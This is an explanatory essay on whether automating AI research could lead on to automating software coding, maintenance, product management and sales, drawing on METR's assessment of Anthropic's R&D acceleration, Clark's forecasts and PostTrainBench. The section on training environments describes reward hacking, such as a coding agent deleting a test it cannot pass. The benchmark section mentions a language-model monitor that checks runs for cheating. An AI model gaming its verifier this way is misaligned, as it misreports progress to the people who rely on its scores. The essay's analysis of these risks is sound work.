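# Could AI that automates AI research go on to automate coding, maintenance, product management and sales in turn?

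## The argument that each model could automate the next stage of work

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do, with or without human direction. OpenAI pursues it openly, as do several start-ups. Some forecasters expect the effects to reach well past research. They think a developer that has automated much of its own research can use the extra capacity to train a model for another kind of work, and then another, until AI handles most of what a software company does.

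The argument comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a more capable successor, which then helps more with the next. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces recursive self-improvement to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to be better still, and would soon far surpass people. Good was writing about machines that get better at designing machines, and it doesn't follow that they would also get better at maintaining an old billing system or closing a sale.

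### How a model learns a job

Developers make a language model in two broad steps. In pre-training, the model gains general knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. Post-training then fits the model to particular tasks and behaviour. Post-training can produce large gains by itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

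Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The verifier can be a test, a program or a scoring guide. For code, it can be a set of automated tests that the program passes or fails. Training is more elaborate for an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a browser or email. An agent practises in a training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and a way to score results. An environment for sales work might contain a copy of a customer database, an inbox and some simulated buyers.

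Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, interviewed people about these environments. Maths and coding tasks came first, and office work, such as filing reports or navigating the sales software Salesforce, is now a major area of growth. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might delete a test it cannot pass, and if the verifier rewards that, the model learns to delete tests.

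### From code to customer

Bringing software to a paying customer takes at least four kinds of work. Coding turns a description into a working program. Maintenance engineers keep the program working after release by fixing the bugs that users report, updating outside components and restoring service when something breaks. Product managers decide what to build and for whom. They talk to customers, choose between their requests and judge afterwards whether a change helped. Sales staff find buyers, persuade them and agree on terms.

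The order matters because each stage gives worse feedback than the one before. A test suite can check new code within minutes. A careless repair may cause problems a year later, and a product decision can be judged only by how thousands of people behave over months. In sales, a human buyer may say no and never explain why. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, so it would probably be easiest to apply to coding and much harder to apply to product decisions and sales.

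### The premises

Put as a list, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research.
2. Automated research makes it cheap to train a model for a new job.
3. Someone, human or AI, can turn the next job into training tasks with a verifier that is hard to fool.
4. The trained model works well enough for firms to use it.
5. The revenue, data and labour that it yields help with the following stage.

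Everything below the first line has to hold again at each stage. As an illustration, if each handover (coding to maintenance, maintenance to product management, product management to sales) had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all three work would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. They are probably not independent, since a lab that has learned to build one good environment has learned something about building the next, and that would raise the figure. Still, someone who finds each step plausible can reasonably doubt that all three will work.

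The cost of training a model for a new job includes both skilled labor and computing power. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates the computing cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that an attempt at a task will soon run to 500,000 tokens (fragments of text), that a million tokens cost $15, and that the model makes 64 attempts at each task. Each task would then cost $480 for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. At $2,400 per task, a job that required 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million in computing, which a large lab can afford. Automated researchers would save the salaries of the people who design the tasks, but they would cut the computing bill only if they found training methods that needed fewer or shorter attempts. Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants customers to pay more for better tasks,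 and a lab that runs its own hardware may pay less than $15 per million tokens.

### Transfer or targeted training

The list hides a disagreement about how gains get from one job to another.

In the transfer version of the argument, automated researchers build a better general model, and it turns out to be good at maintenance or sales although nobody trained it on either. If this transfer of skill to fields outside the training is strong enough, nobody has to turn sales into training tasks, and the cost of training for each new job hardly matters. This version instead requires skill learned on code and research to carry over to work that looks quite different, a condition missing from the list.

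The targeted version of the argument assumes that little skill transfers from one job to another. Each job therefore needs its own environments, verifiers and training runs, which automated researchers would supply faster than human staff could. This version requires all five premises to hold, and it depends most on the one about training tasks.

The two routes, transferring skills from other work and building new training for each field, overlap. An AI that builds a training environment for sales has to know what good selling looks like. If it wasn't trained on selling, that knowledge must come by transfer or from hired experts, and whether AI can design training for a field it does not know is disputed. A better general model should also need fewer tasks to learn a given job. A mixture of the two routes seems likelier than either alone, and the practical question is how much of the work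 in each new field the developer has to do from scratch.

In a more ambitious form of the transfer version, automated researchers discover a new way of learning that lets models pick up any job from experience, as people do. Dwarkesh Patel rejects this hope in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for the better part of a century. His objection has less force against the targeted version, which needs only existing training methods.

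### Why labs would automate themselves first

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka gives a reason why automation would happen in this order. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. Paleka asks why AI progress is so much more apparent in coding than elsewhere. He answers that people judge progress by what they see in their own work, and that the AI industry, which is too small to have many priorities, had focused on engineering. In his view, coding agents were basically the only competent agents it had produced as of 2025.

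Every lab that is serious about winning wants to automate AI research and development, because a gain there speeds up everything the lab does afterwards, unlike a gain in teaching or fiction writing. Until further effort on acceleration brings diminishing returns, a lab's only reasons to automate anything else are to earn money or to attract investors and staff.

Paleka predicts from this that AI research automation should advance fairly steadily, because the whole industry works on it constantly and few easy gains remain. Other occupations should see a delay and then a jump. He expects a year or two in which publicly available models are "severely underelicited" outside AI research, meaning that they could do far more than people have got them to do. Once the labs are done with their own work, it makes sense to automate the rest quickly, and a teacher will experience the change as more abrupt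 than a researcher did.

He fits this into a history of three phases:

- Before large-scale training, progress was intentional. Developers trained a system on a specific dataset, or even wrote the code for a specific task.
- From 2019 to 2023 it was largely unintentional. Developers trained ever larger models on broad internet data, and the models improved at everything at once.
- Now it is intentional again, and models improve where developers supply carefully chosen data and training environments.

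A fourth phase may follow, in which reinforcement learning reaches the scale at which skills start to carry over to untrained tasks, as happened with GPT-3 after broad training on text. Paleka expects smaller gains this time because the remaining capabilities are more specialised and less related to one another. His view is therefore closer to the targeted version of the argument.

His argument explains why research comes first, but not why maintenance would come before sales. If labs finish automating research and then turn to everything else, they could automate the later stages in any order, or at the same time. His argument also doesn't require each stage to fund the next. In a related post, Paleka compares four levels for studying automation (the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy) and concludes that the lab has the most power over its own acceleration. It knows its bottlenecks,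 it can record its researchers at work and train models on the recordings, and any improvement in its productivity helps it make the next one. Gains in the wider economy also help by paying for more computing, but he treats that as a second-order effect.

He also makes the opening premise easier to satisfy than it sounds. AI can speed up research without becoming an independent researcher, by writing code from instructions, running experiments, checking for bugs and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and labs can train AI to do them by scoring its work or by imitation. Research taste is harder to train because evidence about whether an idea was good is scarce and arrives late. The other jobs probably divide the same way. For example, it is easier to train AI to write a product manager's meeting notes than to decide what to build.

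Some of the evidence since 2025 fits Paleka's account poorly. Epoch AI found growth in office-work environments, which suggests that effort is already going into other jobs before anyone has finished automating AI research. Patel infers from the labs' behaviour that they do not really expect an automated researcher soon, since a lab that did would not need to train a consultant's skills into its models by hand. Paleka's exception for earning money covers some of this. But if the exception is large, labs will neglect other jobs less than he predicted, and the jump will be smaller.

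Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further and dispute the order itself. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AIs probably won't "first automate science, then automate everything else", because most research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning. They support this by having GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises another of their arguments, that R&D has historically contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth. That figure is relevant to where the economic value lies, but much less so to what a lab will automate first. The argument about tasks is stronger, but AI research is unusual among sciences in that nearly all of it happens on computers. Barnett is now a co-founder of Mechanize, so he has a commercial stake in the view that other jobs are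 worth automating directly.

### Clark's forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, an essay published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30% for 2027. He expected a demonstration with a model well behind the frontier within a year or two. The argument requires less than full automation, since "much of AI research" could be automated while people still choose the direction.

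Clark's evidence is a set of benchmark trends, each of which he admits is flawed. In 2022, GPT-3.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take about 12 hours. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

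From this he concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is less certain about research. He thinks engineering may be enough, because ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and the field mostly advances by making a working system bigger and fixing what breaks. Uncreative systems could do that, though more slowly than inventive ones. He keeps the 2027 figure at 30% because he is unsure how creative AI can be. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, he says, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent the way forward.

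Clark's evidence is more useful on research than on the later stages, because none of his benchmarks tests product management or sales, and most measure work that a program can score. He still expects AI to multiply productivity in everything it is used for. He also takes the same evidence to show that AI systems are getting better at running businesses, which could eventually lead to companies with no human staff.

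He does name the main obstacle, Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about bottlenecks. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole gets faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With 80% of the work going ten times faster, the overall speed-up is about 3.6. If that 80% took no time, the speed-up would be only 5. The law applies both to a lab waiting for computing power and to a software firm whose customers take three months to sign.

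OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives one lab's evidence on both halves of that formula. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents in its research organisation now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Yet very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

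### Companies with this plan

OpenAI describes automated research as a route to cheaper intelligence and better safety work, and does not name other occupations as the next step. Some start-ups come closer to doing so. Recursive says on its home page that it will first focus on the science of AI, and that "the playbook we create will soon allow us to revolutionize every scientific discipline." *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, one of the company's investors, lists therapies, batteries and fusion as later targets. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), the company announced its first public results, which were records on three benchmarks, including NanoChat and the NanoGPT Speedrun. Those two benchmarks involve training small language models, so they bear only on the first step of the plan, AI research.

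Mirendil plans to sell the capacity to others. It had no product when it raised $200 million in June, according to The Next Web (2026). Its investor Kleiner Perkins says that a team using AI for chemistry or robotics currently has to become a frontier AI lab first, and that Mirendil wants to remove that requirement. This is the targeted version offered as a service, with automated researchers doing the training for a customer who knows the field.

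Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, comes closest to having a plan for ordinary business work. *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, published by The Decoder, reports that the company is starting with its own research and looking for learning methods beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning. Its description on Reach Capital's job board gives the hypothetical example of a corner store with the logistics of a multinational, but doesn't explain how the store would get them. No company discussed here sets out the sequence from coding through maintenance and product management to sales, which remains the forecasters' extrapolation.

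### What would count for or against each premise

1. **AI takes over much of AI research.** More code and more experiments are weak evidence, since both can rise while the real bottleneck stays put. Better evidence would be models that improve faster for the same computing power, or agents that finish week-long projects with fewer and fewer interventions. If the number of experiments keeps climbing and the models get better no faster than before, the premise is in trouble.

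2. **Training for a new job becomes cheap.** The thing to watch is the full cost, in staff time and computing, of bringing a model to a fixed standard in an occupation it was poor at. A Mirendil customer who managed this without hiring AI specialists would be a good sign. It would count against the premise if labs went on paying large numbers of human experts to write tasks long after automating their own engineering.

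3. **The next job can become training tasks.** Scores inside the simulated workplace settle very little. The premise gains support when a model that improved there also does better at the real job, according to people who had no hand in building the verifier. If simulated sales rise and real ones don't, the model has learned the simulator. A jump in some job that nobody had trained for would make this premise unnecessary, and would favour the transfer version.

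4. **Firms use the result.** Firms would have to hand over whole responsibilities and stop checking every output, and then renew the contract. High test scores with little use would count against, and such a gap is quite possible: AI as Normal Technology, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, treats capabilities, products and early adoption as separate steps, in line with Arvind Narayanan's objection that a capable model is not yet a working product.

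5. **Each stage helps with the next.** Here one would look for a maintenance agent's repair logs turning up in the training of a product-management agent, or for each stage taking less time and money than the one before. If sales agents succeeded before maintenance agents did, or all the stages arrived together, automation might still be going very well, but the stages would not be feeding one another.

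## How much AI already speeds up AI development at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the opening premise, that AI takes over much of AI research, comes from a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks there and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the gain. Readers can't check much of this because, according to a notice at the start of the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

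### What METR had access to

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, computing figures for many parts of the work, headcounts, code output and spending on agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive.

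In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell which one explains any given redaction.

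METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. If anything, these circumstances would have pushed METR towards a report that Anthropic would find comfortable, so they give little reason to think it inflated the result.

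### The bend in the benchmark scores

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were given different tests. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

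For example, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19, and Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in the past year. This doesn't mean that the models became twice as good or that customers got twice the value. The comparison assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents about as much progress as a point lower down. That is hard to check, particularly now that the models are close to full marks on many of the benchmarks.

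The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own earlier figures were lower. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

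When METR varied its method, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's progress look too small beside theirs.

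The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, using a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves a trend only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Benjamin Todd had raised a similar possibility when Mythos appeared, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, and a lab can't keep making jumps of that size. Todd also thought that Anthropic might have been behind and caught up.

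Other checks support the higher figure. METR reran the analysis with different benchmarks and statistical methods and with certain models left out, and almost every version still gave a figure near two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the smaller gain found by comparing Anthropic with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but says he came away convinced. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

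Shlegeris's reply is fair, but it relies on evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can examine. The public data are decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but they fit 1.4 about as well as 1.9. Preferring the higher number requires giving some weight to METR's judgement about the unpublished evidence. METR is less sure than the confidence interval suggests. Its overall conclusion is "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That wider range allows for doubts about the index and for the unpublished evidence, and METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

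### Why more computing power doesn't explain it

Growth in computing power could also explain the bend, but only if that growth sped up at around the same time. Anthropic was adding chips throughout the period, so growing compute already explains part of the earlier slope. Suppose a lab triples its training compute one year and gains 10 index points as a result. If it triples compute again the next year, it should gain roughly 10 more points, and the line stays straight.

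METR had training compute figures for many parts of the work, and says it is confident that no such change in compute growth caused the acceleration. It seems surer of this than of almost anything else in the assessment. The finding also meets the earlier test for this premise, that models should improve faster than extra computing power can explain.

Ord's objection may still be partly right. A lab can expand its compute steadily but use an unusually large amount of it on one model, which would make the scores jump without any change in the overall trend. The reruns that left out particular models are evidence against this, but a reader would need the redacted figures to settle the question.

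### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls the figure substantially uncertain, and the public version omits most of the reasoning. Other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have set off the change, and METR thinks other causes probably did play a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that they don't explain why the faster pace has lasted, which is part of the case for AI. The timing also fits, because the pace increased around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

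The 80% is a share of the *increase* in Anthropic's rate of progress. If the rate went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2. The speed-up from AI would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since Anthropic's staff were already using AI tools during the baseline period and the comparison leaves out any help they got then.

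People remain in charge of most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet do major work by itself on the parts of training that matter most, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might. One employee said that promising directions turn up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." The person still supplies the ideas and decides which results to follow. AI speeds up the work by testing ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time to try.

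### Why METR gave little weight to a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the benchmark trend suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

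METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options, and noted earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR has also had trouble measuring productivity directly. It found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the new data are unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably lost the people who gained most from it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made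 it unclear how long each task took. The first two problems are common in experiments on people, but the third is new and will probably get worse.

It also isn't clear what an answer of "12 times" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking, with no AI. The author considered that very unlikely. Someone answering a Slack poll may be making a looser comparison, such as how long it would have taken to write all of this week's code by hand, even though they would never have written most of that code without Claude.

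Amdahl's law, the bottleneck rule from the previous section, shows how a large personal gain and a modest company-wide one can both be real. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole gets done about twice as fast. For example, a researcher may well finish the analysis in a twelfth of the time but still wait as long as before for the next training run.

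### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures

Anthropic also publishes the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness because the models were in effect classifying their own contribution. Still, such a large increase in six months probably didn't come from rating errors alone.

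The index is consistent with METR's description of AI as an assistant when we apply Amdahl's formula. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach the 1.7 worked out above, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.2 times as fast with Claude's help. That seems quite achievable at a company where Claude now writes most of the code. The calculation is crude because it assumes that tasks are done one after another and that a quarter of the work takes a quarter of the time. But it suggests that a lab can double its pace while people still lead most of the research.

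Todd extends the index forward and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The last part of the curve is the hardest to predict, because Claude presumably started with the tasks that suited it, and a growing share of the remaining work will be judging what is worth doing. Deciding which large training run to fund, for example, takes a small fraction of the working hours but matters far more than that fraction suggests.

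OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which is a claim about what a system can do under direction. It also reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, which is a measure of activity. Neither shows how fast OpenAI's models are improving. Both labs describe AI doing a great deal of well-defined work while people choose the direction. But only Anthropic has let outsiders compare the effort with the result, so we can't assume that OpenAI has also doubled its pace.

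### Well-specified tasks

METR's estimate applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR also says it is uncertain how its benchmark scores relate to wider real-world ability.

This matters little for coding, where tests settle a lot of questions, but much more for product management and sales. A benchmark can check whether a model's summary of 200 customer complaints mentions the common ones, but it can't easily check whether the company should have built the feature those customers wanted. A grader can mark a sales email for accuracy and tone without knowing whether it would have persuaded anybody. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on everything in the index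 but no faster than before at choosing which features to build or persuading customers.

A faster lab would still be useful in those fields, since it could build simulated customers sooner and run more training on them. But doubling the pace of Anthropic's research won't make buyers sign any sooner, so training that needs real outcomes will still have to wait for them. Of the five premises, METR's finding supports the one about AI research, but it provides very little evidence about whether someone can turn the next job into training tasks.

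The index may also understate progress. METR points out that scores on maths benchmarks haven't accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. This supports doubts about using benchmarks to judge research ability, since the scores can miss a real change. It is weaker evidence about sales, because mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

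### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic had reason to care whether the speedup was above or below twofold, because its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its AI development less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

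METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

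McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly". He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, in the latest filing for its public share offering, says it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects of its next models, and is evaluating the implications.

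The measurement has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide for a rule that depends on whether the answer is 1.97 or 2.03. Anthropic's August wording was defensible as a statement about a central estimate, but it would have been much more informative to say that the figure was roughly two and that Anthropic wasn't sure whether it was above or below.

### When the acceleration would feed itself

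A lab that moves twice as fast because of AI has not necessarily started a runaway process. Growth economists have a simple model, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in the 1990s, that shows what else has to be true. In a version suited to AI research, it says

g = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, meaning how much its models can do with a given amount of computing power, and g is the yearly growth rate of A. R is the amount of research effort, from people and AI together. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. At lower values, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The constant c sets the units.

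Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the lab do twice as much research on the same hardware, so R rises in step with A and the formula becomes

g = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down, unless the lab keeps adding chips or people.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, then λ − β = 0.1, and each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 11.2 and the third 10.4. With β = 0.7 instead, the second takes 13.8 months and the third nearly 16. These values are invented for the example, and nobody knows the true ones well enough to be confident which case applies.

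The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the research. If doubling A raises total research effort by only 40%, growth in the first example slows down instead of speeding up, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 10%. A lab whose AI mainly assists its researchers is in roughly this position.

This affects how to interpret METR's result. With λ at 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its research effort to double its rate of progress, and more than quadruple it if ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic may have increased its effort by roughly that much, largely with AI. But a single large increase in effort would produce the same bend in the scores as a feedback loop. After a single increase, the pace of progress would level off and then fall as the easy ideas ran out, whereas in a loop each new model would raise the pace further. A year of data since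 October 2025, covering only a handful of models, is not much evidence for distinguishing between the two.

METR leans towards expecting more acceleration. It saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would block progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't use them to estimate β.

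Several people who follow this closely have substantially changed their forecasts since the assessment came out. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and, because of the result, thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is much more likely within one to two years than he did before. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

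λ being larger than β is not enough to support forecasts that short. The condition holds in the first example above, yet after five doublings, which take more than four years, the lab is progressing only about 40% faster than at the start. Real labs may double their algorithmic efficiency more than once a year, which would shorten this schedule. But a near-runaway within a year or two would still require a wide margin between the two exponents, or a new kind of model that makes much better use of each hour of research. METR's evidence fits a wide margin and a narrow one about equally well.

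## AI agents that train other models

Researchers can test directly whether an AI can produce a model for a given job. They give an agent a base model (one that has been through pre-training but not post-training), a benchmark and a limited amount of computing time, then test the model it returns. Agents have become much better at this over the past year. They do far worse at research without a score to improve, and much of the work in a software company has no such score.

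### The training loop

The agent has to search for a good training recipe. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, writes the task as

s* = arg max E(θ_s)

Here s is a recipe (which data to use and how to train on them), θ_s is the model that comes out, and E is that model's score on the benchmark. The ideal is the recipe with the highest score, s*. There is only time to try a few, so the agent submits the best model it has found. The usual steps are:

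1. Run the benchmark on the base model to get a starting score.
2. Find training data on the web, or generate some.
3. Write a training script and run it.
4. Run the benchmark on the new model.
5. Keep the new model if it beats the best so far, then change something and go back to step 2.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several loops of this kind. In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and a program scores each version. AIDE2, from the company Weco, applies the same idea to the loop itself by testing changes to an automated experimenter's tools and instructions and keeping the ones that score better.

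*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one run from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, to teach Google's small model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent searched the web for coding examples, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove examples that matched the test problems. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The new model wouldn't load until the agent downloaded a missing file, and it then scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. Using Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

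None of this took much insight, and a bad guess about training time wasted more than half the budget. But the agent noticed each problem and fixed it without help.

### PostTrainBench

That run was one of many in PostTrainBench, which pairs four small open models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school and competition maths, graduate-level science, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. Agents start with no code or data and may use any training method, but they may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model inspects each run for cheating, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

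Each model the agent trains is compared with the developers' own post-trained version. Teams of experts made those versions using thousands of chip-hours, while the agent gets ten.

The overall score weights each benchmark in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score), so benchmarks on which the developers gained little count for more. With these weights, if the base models score b overall, the official models o and the agent's models a, then (a − b) / (o − b) is the average share of the gap that the agent closed across the seven benchmarks. The last column below gives that share. The four most recent rows, from Opus 4.8 down, use the scores in *TrainExplorer*, and the rest come from Rank and colleagues.

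| Model tested | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
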